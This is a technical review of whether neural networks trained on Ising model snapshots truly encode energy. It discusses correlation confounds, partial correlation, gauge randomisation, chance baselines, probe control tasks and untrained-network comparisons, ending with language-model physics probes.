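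The first layer's lack of correlation with E and |M| follows from the data, because no weighted sum of spins can correlate with either quantity in a data set that treats up and down alike. The layer must still contain information about both quantities, in a form that a linear correlation misses, since the later layers receive only its output. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it appears to contain none.

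A neuron in the second layer can correlate with energy because its inputs have passed through ReLU. But its input covers only part of the grid, a patch of 4 by 4 spins with the smaller filters or 7 by 7 with the larger ones, and the energy of a patch only roughly indicates the energy of the whole grid. The fully connected layer can add up the patches, which would explain why its neurons correlate so much more closely with energy.

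The correlations in the last hidden layer also show that energy can be decoded linearly from the second layer. They are computed from pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the second layer's outputs. Each fully connected neuron is therefore a linear probe on the second layer, although Manning-Coe and colleagues compare the last hidden layer to a nonlinear probe. Unlike an ordinary probe's weights, the neuron's weights were trained to sort phases rather than to predict energy. A correlation of 0.99 on the test snapshots corresponds to an R² of about 0.98.

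Nearly all of the 100 neurons match the energy, but the independent evidence comes from the different seeds, not from the number of neurons. The neurons all take the same 64 values as input. If training makes one weighted sum of these values useful for telling the phases apart, many neurons can end up computing roughly that sum, with different scales and signs.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

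How accurately a neuron with a correlation of 0.99 tracks the energy depends on the spread of energies in the test set. By Onsager's formula, the average energy of 256 spins rises from about −508 at the lowest temperature in the experiment to about −185 at the highest. Including the scatter at each temperature, the energies have a standard deviation of about 120. A correlation of 0.99 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, so the best estimate of the energy from the neuron's pre-activation is typically off by about 17, equivalent to miscounting the unlike pairs by eight or nine.

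Quite different calculations can reach this correlation. One example is to divide the grid into separate 2 by 2 blocks and count only the unlike pairs inside them, ignoring half of the 512 pairs. On random spins, this count has a correlation of only 0.71 with the energy. Over the experiment's range of temperatures, the correlation is about 0.99, because heating raises the number of unlike pairs both inside and between blocks. It would be much lower at a single high temperature. The reported correlation therefore shows that the neurons follow the energy closely across the data set, but not that they compute the energy's formula.

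The correlation of 0.9 with |M| is not evidence of a second stored quantity either. If a neuron's correlations with energy and |M| are 0.99 and 0.9 in absolute value, then the correlation between energy and |M| in that data set must be between 0.83 and 0.95 in absolute value. A neuron that computed only the energy would therefore match |M| about as well as these neurons did. By the same reasoning, some of the match with energy could come from other quantities that vary with it. Partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after accounting for a third, would help separate these quantities, but Manning-Coe and colleagues did not report any.

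### The seeds that followed magnetisation

The results were less uniform after grokking. In three of the seeds, many neurons in the fully connected layer clearly did not track the energy and instead correlated with M itself, including its sign. Those networks seem to have learned a different solution. Neurons that are linear in M can still sort most snapshots correctly, as in the hand-built network of Carrasquilla and Melko.

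Test accuracy would hardly reveal the difference, because a network that relies on |M| should fail on striped snapshots, and the data contained only a few of these. Across seeds, final accuracies on the Ising task were within 5% of one another, while final losses, which also depend on the confidence of each prediction, varied by more than 50%. Testing the three networks on striped snapshots alone would show whether they depended on magnetisation.

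These three seeds weaken the paper's main conclusion that grokked and steadily trained networks learn the same features. The conclusion fits most of the Ising runs, but a minority of grokked networks apparently represented another quantity, at least in part. One seed persistently failed to grok at high multipliers. If it is one of the three, only two grokked networks are exceptions. With ten seeds, the true share of exceptions is uncertain either way.

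### How the match develops during training

To follow thousands of epochs, the team needed one number per layer in place of a correlation for every neuron. They gave each neuron k a weight equal to its share of the layer's total pre-activation, ignoring signs, and combined the absolute correlations:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_i |z_k^i|}{\sum_i \sum_{k'} |z_{k'}^i|}, \qquad \tilde r = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k} w_k\,|r_k|$$

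Here i runs over the test snapshots, k′ over all neurons in the layer, and |L| is the number of neurons. The weights reduce the contribution of neurons whose pre-activations stay near zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an average pre-activation of size 9 and correlates perfectly with the energy, and the second has an average size of 1 and no correlation. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the weighted average correlation is 0.9, compared with a plain average of 0.5.

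The formula as printed then divides by the number of neurons, which gives 0.45. The division is unnecessary because the weights already add up to one, and it means that a perfect layer of 100 neurons would score only 0.01. It does not change the shape of one layer's curve over time, but scores for layers of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

A more serious drawback of the weights is that a neuron whose pre-activations all lie between −20 and −10 gets a large weight, although its output after ReLU is always zero. The score can therefore rise or fall because of neurons that have no effect on the network's output. For each observable, the team also tracked the fraction of neurons that matched it best and those neurons' share of the total pre-activation.

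All three measures stayed roughly constant during the grokking plateau, when the network has fitted the training data but still does badly on new data. The match with energy improved only when accuracy on new data did. Manning-Coe and colleagues also studied modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In that task, the features improved throughout the plateau, and some steadily trained networks could be compressed 25-fold, five times as much as grokked ones.

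The direction of the updates suggests why nothing developed in the Ising network. During the plateau, the parameters moved almost straight towards zero, as expected if weight decay dominates. Shrinking every weight by the same factor makes the pre-activations smaller but, apart from the effect of the biases, doesn't change their pattern across snapshots. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so their correlation with energy stays the same.

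*Grokking in the Ising Model* (Hutchison and Yevick, 2025) later found a similar sequence in a different network. Hutchison and Yevick trained a network with four fully connected hidden layers to sort 4,000 snapshots of an 8 by 8 grid into four energy bands. After the network had fitted the training data, its hidden activity still showed no clear structure. As grokking began, the activity separated into clusters that corresponded to the energy bands. This is weaker evidence that a network finds energy unprompted, because the labels were themselves energy classes, but it agrees with the earlier result that the structure appears only when performance on new data improves. Hutchison and Yevick also state that grokking is largely suppressed in convolutional networks. Manning-Coe and colleagues' convolutional network did grok, though only with unusually large initial weights.

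A network trained on Ising snapshots may learn another quantity before energy. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct 16 by 16 snapshots without phase labels. In many of these networks, the reconstructions reproduced the magnetisation first and the energy, which depends on finer detail, only later. Deep networks trained at moderate or fast rates got stuck before learning either. Reconstruction rewards a network early on for getting overall brightness right, whereas the phase task with striped snapshots penalises reliance on brightness. The order in which quantities appear therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the physics.

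In both kinds of training, the Ising network's match with energy kept improving well after accuracy and loss had levelled off, so a correlation taken as soon as accuracy rose would have understated the final match. Accuracy depends mainly on placing snapshots on the correct side of one dividing energy, so a neuron can track energy better far from that value without changing any answer. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found a comparable delay in modular arithmetic when measuring how many independent directions a network's internal representation of its inputs occupies. This number was three to five times its eventual value when the network began to generalise, and it kept falling for at least 10,000 further updates. Truong recommends checking that a measure has levelled off before treating it as a property of the finished network.

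### From correlation to calculation

The paper concludes that the network learns the energy. Manning-Coe's abstract for a physics conference, *Same features, different encodings*, goes further, stating that "the model learns to calculate the energy of a snapshot". The correlations support the more limited claim that, in most runs, the last hidden layer carries a signal that follows the energy closely on new snapshots and develops as the network begins to generalise.

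Manning-Coe and colleagues did not use an untrained network of the same design as a baseline, which would help show whether the signal came from learning. Random filters followed by ReLU can respond to disorder too, and the last layer might match the energy fairly well before any training. The training curves give partial evidence of learning, because the match improved when the network generalised, but this improvement alone doesn't show how much of the final 0.99 was due to training.

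They also did not change the energy signal inside the network to see whether the answer changed with it. They removed weights to test how far the network could be compressed, but they chose the weights by size or by general effect on the output, not by their relation to energy, so this test cannot isolate the effect of the energy signal. Nearly all the neurons in front of the output vary with the energy, so the output almost certainly depends on something that varies with it. Establishing whether that something is the energy itself would require an intervention, such as giving the network a striped snapshot and replacing only the part of its activity that encodes the energy with the value from a disordered snapshot.

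## Telling energy from magnetisation, temperature and the class label

A neuron's match with energy is specific if the neuron tracks energy itself rather than another quantity that varies with it. As the temperature of a simulation rises, the energy of its snapshots rises, their absolute magnetisation |M| falls, and their label switches from ordered to disordered at the critical temperature. Temperature, |M| and the label could therefore each confound the correlations of about 0.99 that Manning-Coe and colleagues found between energy and the neurons in the last hidden layer.

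Onsager's formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly a neuron could correlate with energy if it tracked another quantity instead. For equilibrium snapshots spread evenly over the experiment's temperatures, differences between temperatures account for about 94% of the variance in energy, and scatter among snapshots at the same temperature accounts for the other 6%. A neuron that depended on temperature alone could therefore reach a correlation of √0.94, or 0.97, with energy. A neuron that took one value for ordered snapshots and another for disordered ones would reach about 0.88. For |M|, the published correlations imply a correlation with energy between 0.83 and 0.95. The observed 0.99 is higher than all of these, but not by much.

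### One hundred neurons and one decision

The class label needs particular care because the network's answer depends only on the difference between its two output neurons, which is a single weighted sum of the 100 activations in the last hidden layer. Training can therefore turn all 100 neurons into scaled copies of one variable, the strength of the evidence for "ordered" over "disordered".

At equilibrium, the best possible decision variable always decreases as energy increases, but not linearly. For the temperatures in this experiment, its slope is several times steeper at both ends of the energy range than near the critical energy. Even so, a rough calculation from Onsager's energies gives a correlation with energy of about 0.98 in magnitude. A layer that encoded only this variable would therefore look much like the layer that Manning-Coe and colleagues describe.

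Two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.99 with energy must have a correlation of at least 0.96 in absolute value with each other, so the 100 matches are not independent evidence. Networks trained on images show similar redundancy. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept only a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, without retraining. In a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, about 50 of the 512 neurons were enough to keep training accuracy close to 100%. A linear map from such a subset could also reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were uncorrelated. This redundancy appeared only when training included weight decay and the network fitted its training data without error.

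A linear probe on all 100 Ising neurons would show whether they share their errors. An energy estimate from one neuron with a correlation of 0.99 is typically off by about 17. Averaging across the neurons would reduce this error to about 2 if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 17 if they all carried the same decision variable.

Another approach is to give the network a task with more than two answers. Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, trained networks to identify which of 20 temperatures a 16 by 16 snapshot came from. The best possible score for each answer is

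$$s_K = -K E + F(K)$$

where K is the inverse temperature 1/T and F(K) is a constant for each temperature. The 20 scores are straight lines in energy with different slopes, so a network can compute all of them from the energy, whereas a single ordered-or-disordered verdict would not be enough. Kashiwa and colleagues' convolutional network had three neurons before the output. Two had pre-activations that were linear in energy, and the third always output zero after ReLU. This is better evidence for energy than a match in a two-way task, because the network needed a graded quantity.

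A fully connected network on the same task followed the magnetisation M instead. It identified the temperature correctly for 16.8% of snapshots, compared with 35.9% for the convolutional network. No method could exceed 40.1%, because the energies of snapshots from neighbouring temperatures overlap. Extra hidden neurons added little to the fully connected network. With 80 of them, the output weights followed only two patterns, both already present with three hidden neurons.

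### Ranking and partial correlation

Manning-Coe and colleagues chose between candidate quantities by ranking their correlations with individual neurons. In every seed, energy had a higher correlation than M or |M| with most neurons in the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer. However, they did not include temperature, the label or the decision variable, so the ranking cannot show how energy compares with those.

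Ranking by Pearson correlation also favours the candidate whose relation to the neuron is closest to linear. If each spin in a snapshot is up or down independently, with an average value of m, then the product of two neighbours averages m² and the energy of the 16 by 16 grid averages −512m². Across three typical snapshots with m equal to 0, 0.5 and 1, a neuron that computes m² has a correlation of −1 with energy and 0.96 with |M|. Energy would rank first, even though the neuron doesn't use any information about which spins are neighbours.

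Suchsland and Wessel also studied a network trained on the XY model, in which each spin is an angle and the energy depends on the cosines of the differences between neighbouring angles. One neuron's pre-activation, plotted against energy, formed a narrow, almost straight line, yet the network sorted snapshots less accurately than a simple threshold on energy did. They attribute this to the network adding up the angle differences rather than their cosines, which gives only a rough estimate of the energy.

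Partial correlation goes further than ranking, because it first removes what a third variable predicts about the other two. In the notation of *Studying alternative splicing regulatory networks through partial correlation analysis*, which uses it to separate the effects of related genes, the partial correlation of a and b given c is

$$r_{ab \cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\, r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ac}^2)(1 - r_{bc}^2)}}$$

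For the Ising neurons, r is 0.99 with energy and 0.90 with |M|, ignoring signs. Manning-Coe and colleagues did not publish the correlation between energy and |M|, so assume that it is also 0.90. The neuron's partial correlation with |M| given the energy is then

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.99 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.99^2)(1-0.90^2)}} = \frac{0.009}{0.0615} \approx 0.15$$

and its partial correlation with the energy given |M| is

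$$\frac{0.99 - 0.90 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.90^2)(1-0.90^2)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.19} \approx 0.95$$

In this example, energy explains nearly all of the match with |M|, but the match with energy remains after accounting for |M|. The first result depends heavily on the assumed figure, as the table shows.

| Assumed correlation between energy and absolute magnetisation | Neuron and energy, given absolute magnetisation | Neuron and absolute magnetisation, given energy |
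|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.92 |

The link with energy is secure because the two published correlations put it at about 0.95 or higher, whatever figure we assume. The link with |M| is unstable because it concerns only the 2% of the neuron's variance that energy doesn't explain. Even a partial correlation of 0.79 would account for little more than 1% of the neuron's total variance. With 1,000 test snapshots, a partial correlation of 0.15 would be more than four standard errors from zero but would account for only about 0.04% of the total variance.

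A neuron can also follow a mixture of quantities. If energy and |M| had a correlation of 0.85, the best linear description of the Ising neuron would be about four parts energy to one part |M|. Some interpretability tools can create such mixtures themselves, including sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few units for the features in the data merges correlated ones. In a toy case with one unit and two features, where the second feature occurred only with the first, the unit represented the first plus about a quarter as much of the second. A researcher using an autoencoder to look for energy could therefore find a blend of energy and magnetisation that the original network did not contain.

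Partial correlation removes only linear relations, which matters for the Ising result. The neuron that computes m² would be mistaken for an energy neuron, because its partial correlation with energy given |M| is −1.

The other weakness is that the control variable may be a poor proxy for the quantity the neuron actually tracks. Suppose a neuron tracks only the total size of the local magnetisation, which has a correlation of 0.95 with energy. A researcher controls instead for |M|, which has a correlation of 0.90 with local magnetisation and is related to energy only through it. The neuron's partial correlation with energy is still 0.80, although energy would add nothing if the researcher controlled for local magnetisation. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this kind of error is common in the social sciences.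 In some of their simulations, the false positive rate approached 100%, and it was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measurements. Physicists can compute every rival quantity exactly from the spins, but they may still control for the wrong one.

### Holding the temperature or the class fixed

Comparing snapshots from a single temperature holds both temperature and the class label fixed, since the label depends only on temperature. A neuron that computed the energy exactly would still have a correlation of 1 with it. A neuron with a correlation of 0.99 across all temperatures could have a much lower correlation within a single one. If its typical error of 17 is the same at all temperatures, its correlation with energy would be about 0.93 at the critical temperature, where energies vary widely, but only about 0.5 at T = 1.5, where they vary by about 11. The average within-temperature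 correlation would be about 0.87. For a neuron that tracked temperature through a property of the spins unrelated to energy, the correlation would fall to zero.

Manning-Coe and colleagues did not report this test. Their 1,000 test snapshots include only about 20 per temperature, too few for a precise correlation, but they ran 1,000 simulations at each temperature, which would be enough. Weinmann and Klopotek's autoencoder data are even more suitable. Their training data alone came from 30 independent starting points at each of five temperatures around the transition, with 2,000 snapshots from each, and they kept only every millionth step so that successive snapshots would be nearly independent.

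The opposite comparison, between snapshots with the same energy but different temperatures, is uninformative at equilibrium. At a fixed energy, a snapshot's other properties carry no information about its temperature, so every neuron has the same average activation on the hot and cold snapshots, whatever it computes.

Fixing the temperature doesn't always separate energy from |M|. In cold snapshots with k isolated down spins among up spins, E = −512 + 8k and |M| = 256 − 2k, so their correlation across such snapshots is exactly −1. The relationship is much weaker in hot snapshots. For completely random spins on this grid, the correlation between E and M² is only −0.13. A neuron that still tracks energy closely at a high temperature is therefore not tracking total magnetisation, but it may be tracking local magnetisation or counting only some of the pairs.

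Comparing snapshots within one class is a weaker test, because the temperature still varies. It rules out a neuron that simply switches between two values, but not a graded decision variable, which also falls with energy inside each class. The shape of the relation between pre-activation and energy is more informative. An energy neuron's pre-activation is linear in energy, while the best decision variable at equilibrium follows a curve that flattens near the critical energy. This comparison could not tell the two apart if a real network's decision variable happened to be linear too.

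### Snapshots on which the candidates disagree

Researchers can also choose snapshots for which the candidates predict different values. The table lists six such snapshots on the 16 by 16 grid. The last column gives the local magnetisation, which is the absolute value of the sum of the four spins in a 2 by 2 block, averaged over all block positions.

| Snapshot | Energy | Absolute magnetisation | Local magnetisation |
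|---|---|---|---|
| All spins up | −512 | 256 | 4 |
| Two wide stripes | −448 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Eight isolated down spins | −448 | 240 | 3.75 |
| Random spins | near 0 | near 0 | about 1.5 |
| Alternating single columns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | +512 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that follows energy must give the same value for the wide stripes and the eight isolated spins, while one that follows |M| must give very different values. The two snapshots have similar local magnetisation, so this pair cannot rule out a neuron that follows that instead. Alternating columns and the checkerboard can, because they differ in energy by 512 but have the same total and local magnetisation. Turning the alternating columns into alternating rows tests whether a neuron compares only horizontal neighbours. The energy stays at zero, but the number of unlike horizontal pairs falls from 256 to zero.

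The wide stripes can also help to separate energy from the decision. In data that include unfinished simulations, stripes are stronger evidence of a low temperature than their energy alone. A neuron that encoded the decision could therefore respond more strongly to stripes than to eight isolated spins, even though both have the same energy. An equal response would not distinguish energy from the decision, because a network that never learned to recognise stripes would base its decision on energy alone.

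These comparisons depend on a few unusual snapshots. Wide stripes occur in the training data, but single-spin columns and checkerboards practically never do. A network may compute energy accurately for ordinary snapshots and fail on unfamiliar patterns, so failure on a checkerboard would be weaker evidence against a neuron encoding energy than failure on wide stripes. Success on unfamiliar patterns would be stronger evidence that the neuron encodes energy, because a shortcut that works on ordinary snapshots would probably fail on them.

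### Scrambling the spins with a random gauge

Instead of choosing special snapshots, Morishita and Todo changed the whole data set in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter* (2021). They assigned each site i a random value τᵢ of +1 or −1, called a gauge, and multiplied every snapshot by the same pattern:

$$\sigma_i' = \tau_i \sigma_i$$

For example, four up spins with the gauge +, −, −, + become up, down, down, up. Their sum falls from 4 to 0, but multiplying by the gauge again recovers the original spins. An ordered snapshot now looks random, and its ordinary magnetisation is close to zero. The physics doesn't change if the formulas for magnetisation and energy include the gauge:

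$$m' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i \sigma_i', \qquad E = -\sum_{\langle i,j \rangle} \tau_i \tau_j\, \sigma_i' \sigma_j'$$

The first is the generalised magnetisation. In the second, the position of two neighbours determines whether they should be alike or unlike for low energy. A network can no longer succeed by measuring the picture's brightness or the length of its edges, and has to learn the hidden pattern by comparing many snapshots.

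Morishita and Todo trained networks to sort 64 by 64 snapshots into nine temperature classes, eight of them in the disordered phase. They left out lower temperatures because a scrambled cold snapshot is almost a copy of the gauge. Guessing would be 11% accurate, and the theoretical maximum was 99.2%. The fully connected network had three hidden neurons. The convolutional network had eight 2 by 2 filters, applied at every site, followed by two hidden neurons. The accuracies are averages over 1,000 training runs with different gauges and initial weights.

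| Network | Data | Accuracy | What the hidden neurons followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | 21.3% | Magnetisation |
| Fully connected | One gauge | 21.5% | Generalised magnetisation |
| Convolutional | Original | 95.7% | Energy |
| Convolutional | One gauge | 94.2% | Energy, including the gauge |

In the fully connected network, two of the three neurons were linear in the magnetisation, with opposite slopes, and the third was nearly constant. After scrambling, the signs of the first two neurons' weights reproduced the gauge. In more than 75% of runs, Morishita and Todo could recover all 4,096 gauge values from these weights, apart from an overall sign. Some of the other runs recovered a pattern no better than random, and in those networks the neurons did not follow the generalised magnetisation either. Retraining from different initial weights solved the problem.

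The fully connected result is expected if the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Reversing an input spin affects a neuron in exactly the same way as reversing the weight on that spin, so the scrambled task is equivalent to the original for this network, and its accuracy should not change.

The task was harder for the convolutional network because it applies the same filters everywhere, while the gauge varies from site to site. On the original data, the hidden layer gave negative weights to filters that detected four like spins and positive weights to filters that detected mixed blocks, which amounts to estimating the energy. On the scrambled data, each filter used only two of its four weights and so compared one pair of spins. The sign of the next layer's weight at each position depended on whether the filter's pattern agreed with the gauge there. In more than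 90% of runs, Morishita and Todo could tell from the weights which neighbours should be alike and which should differ.

The test therefore rules out the explanation that the neurons match energy only because energy resembles a visible property of the picture, such as the length of its edges. It does not by itself separate energy from magnetisation, because scrambling changes every snapshot reversibly, so energy and the generalised magnetisation vary together exactly as energy and ordinary magnetisation did before. The accuracy does separate them, because magnetisations at neighbouring temperatures in the disordered phase overlap so heavily that no rule based on magnetisation could come close to 94%.

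The test also does not show that a network uses the whole energy. In some runs where recovery failed, the convolutional network had no filters for vertical pairs, or none for horizontal ones, so it could count at most half of the pairs. Morishita and Todo also trained networks on data in which half of the snapshots had one gauge and half had another. The convolutional network's accuracy fell only to 89.4%, and its hidden neurons still followed the energy. Its weights showed that in successful runs it relied on the pairs for which the two gauges agreed, about half of all pairs when the gauges are random.

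## Correlations that arise by chance or come with the input

A network can appear to encode energy when it encodes only temperature, magnetisation or the class label, because these vary with energy. A high correlation can also appear when a network has learned no physical quantity at all. This happens when researchers pick the best of thousands of neurons, count repeated measurements of one system as independent, or use a probe that could calculate the quantity itself or read it directly from the network's input. Each problem needs its own baseline, which is the score the same measurement gives where no learned representation can exist.

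### The best of many neurons

Two unrelated lists of numbers seldom have a correlation of exactly zero, and chance produces larger correlations in shorter lists. For n independent pairs of normally distributed values, the quantity

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives the probability of reaching any correlation r by chance. A researcher who compares m unrelated neurons with the energy and reports only the best match should expect roughly the correlation that one neuron in m exceeds by chance.

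| Unrelated neurons compared | 20 independent energies | 100 independent energies | 640 independent energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The strongest correlation expected by chance depends more on the number of independent energies than on the number of neurons. With 20 energies, searching only 100 neurons produces a correlation of about 0.56 by chance. In the Ising network of Manning-Coe and colleagues, the strongest of all 876 correlations over 1,000 test snapshots would be about 0.10 by chance, so chance cannot account for the 0.99 they found.

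Shuffling the labels gives the chance level without assuming that neurons are independent or normally distributed. The researcher randomly reassigns the energies to the snapshots, then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the best neuron, and records the score. If k of B such shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

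*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's components correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. About one unrelated component in 20 passes this test by chance, and correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations.

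### Many measurements of one trajectory

The table assumes independent energies, but physics data often contain far fewer of these than rows. Suppose a researcher records 20 undisturbed trajectories at 32 time steps each. The data set has 640 rows but only 20 different energies, because energy is conserved along each trajectory. A neuron's fluctuations within a trajectory cannot vary with a constant, so its correlation with energy over all 640 rows is

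$$r = \bar r\,\sqrt{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the correlation between the neuron's 20 trajectory averages and the 20 energies, and s is the share of the neuron's variance that lies between trajectories. If each neuron stays constant within each trajectory, s = 1, and the best of 5,000 neurons unrelated to energy reaches a correlation of 0.74 by chance. If s is one half for every neuron, the best reaches about 0.52. The chance level falls to 0.15 only if a neuron's values are independent from one step to the next, which is unlikely because successive inputs are similar.

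A shuffle therefore has to give all 32 steps of one trajectory the energy of another. Shuffling the 640 rows separately would produce a baseline of about 0.15, regardless of the true chance level.

If a researcher fits a probe to some steps of a trajectory and tests it on others, the probe can score well by identifying the trajectory and outputting the energy it was fitted to. It could even predict energies assigned at random, as long as every step of a trajectory had the same value. Testing the probe only on trajectories that were not used to fit it prevents this.

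When data fall into groups, researchers can also shuffle labels within each group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method to test probes that predict success or failure from a language model's internal states at different positions in its reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves that position's success rate, so a probe that relied only on position would score equally well on the shuffled and real labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels.

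The Ising equivalent would be to shuffle energies among snapshots from the same temperature. Energy depends so strongly on temperature in the 2025 experiment that shuffling would lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.94 for a neuron that computed the energy exactly. For a neuron that tracked only temperature, the correlation would stay at 0.97.

### Probes that calculate the answer

A linear probe on the raw spins of an Ising snapshot cannot predict the energy, but a small convolutional network can calculate it exactly. Such a network, used as a probe, could score perfectly on any layer that preserved the spins, even if the layer had calculated nothing. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring linear probes in models of physical systems: a more flexible probe might itself approximate the physics.

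*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this problem earlier, for language models, by proposing a second task that the probe can learn only by memorising. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The paper defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

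| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising arbitrary tags. In the language model ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

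Later papers questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution is a lookup table that stores a tag for each word, and building one is very different from learning grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends both on the power of the probe and on how easily each word can be identified from the activations.

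Control tasks have a further weakness in physics. Because energy follows a short formula, a probe that cannot memorise random energies might still calculate real ones itself. Applying the same probe to an untrained network or to the raw input is a more direct check.

### Untrained networks and the raw input

Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a quantity was already present in the input, because it also breaks the link between the quantity and the input. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) used both shuffled labels and an untrained network as controls in a study of Wan 2.2, a video generation model. They fed it simulated clips of falling, bouncing and colliding objects, and fitted probes to predict each object's position from the activations. The table gives the average R² on clips not used in the fit.

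| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.388 | 0.769 |
| Trained | 0.709 | 0.878 |
| Trained further on the simulated clips | 0.785 | 0.924 |

With shuffled labels, every score was close to zero, so the untrained network's 0.769 was not due to chance. Jain and Wu attribute it to spatial structure already in the compressed video. Training raised the score by 0.32 with a linear probe but by only 0.11 with the more powerful probe.

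*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result for the language model Pythia-160m. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer, with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers improved it slightly. In the paper's test on film reviews, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the model.

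Untrained neurons can also match magnetisation. Suppose half of a set of Ising snapshots are fully magnetised, up and down equally often, and the rest are random. If a neuron's weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the absolute correlation of its pre-activation with M is close to

$$\lvert r \rvert = \frac{\lvert x \rvert}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}$$

where x is the sum of the weights divided by the standard deviation of that sum. Half of all untrained neurons would exceed 0.56, and the best of 100 would reach about 0.93. In these data, then, a high correlation with magnetisation is weak evidence of learning. Carrasquilla and Melko allowed for this by plotting the pre-activations of their three-neuron network against magnetisation before training as well as after.

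Energy is a better test in the first layer, where no neuron can match it in these data. In deeper layers, the only way to tell how much of the match comes from training is to compare the network with an untrained copy.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

Several of these problems arise in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a language model trained on text rather than on physics simulations represents energy while it forecasts motion. In the revised version, the main model is Qwen3-14B, and the main system is three masses on a line, joined by two springs. The masses, spring constants, rest lengths and starting conditions differ between trajectories.

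Song and colleagues prompted the model to act as a physics simulator and gave it the positions of the three masses at successive time steps. The model then forecast the third mass's position for 32 steps, while they supplied the true positions of the other two. They ran 500 trajectories to collect 20 failed forecasts, which they compared with 20 valid ones.

Each of the model's 40 blocks reads from and adds to a shared list of 5,120 numbers, called the residual stream. Song and colleagues correlated each of these numbers with total energy, kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy. They reported the strongest correlations in each block.

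The correlations were highest for the Lagrangian. They were weak in the early blocks, peaked in the middle and then declined, and kinetic and potential energy followed a similar pattern. The correlations grew as the model received a longer history. The peak for the Lagrangian also rose as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The profile across blocks differed in two other model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. Total energy had substantial correlations in every block, while random numbers of the same scale did not.

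The result for total energy is the hardest to separate from chance. Each group has 20 trajectories, so it has only 20 energies. By chance, the best of about 5,000 independent coordinates would reach a correlation of up to 0.74, and even the thirtieth best would reach about 0.59. Real coordinates are not independent, but this helps little, because the best would still reach 0.56 if they behaved like only 100 independent ones. Variation within trajectories lowers all these figures by the factor √s.

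Whether the random numbers are a fair baseline depends on how Song and colleagues drew them. The supplement describes them only as arbitrary values on the same scale as the energy and does not specify whether each trajectory got one value or each step got a new one. With a new value at every step, there would be 640 independent values, and the highest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.15. The real energies could then correlate far more strongly than the random numbers even if the coordinates had nothing to do with energy. In the first version of the study, the correlations with random numbers fell steadily as the history grew from 64 to 1,024 steps. This hints that each step had its own value, because longer histories would otherwise add no independent random values.

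Kinetic and potential energy escape much of this problem because they change as the masses oscillate. They still do not provide 640 independent values, because successive steps are similar. A common approximation for the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

where a and b are the correlations between successive values of the neuron and of the physical quantity. If both are 0.9, 640 steps count as about 67, and the best of 5,000 unrelated coordinates reaches about 0.44. Differences in average kinetic energy between trajectories would raise this level again.

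The model also cannot calculate the absolute energy from the prompt, because the prompt contains only positions. Doubling every mass and every spring constant would double the energy without changing the motion. At best, the model could estimate the energy from typical masses and spring constants, or track the rise and fall of kinetic energy within a trajectory up to an unknown scale.

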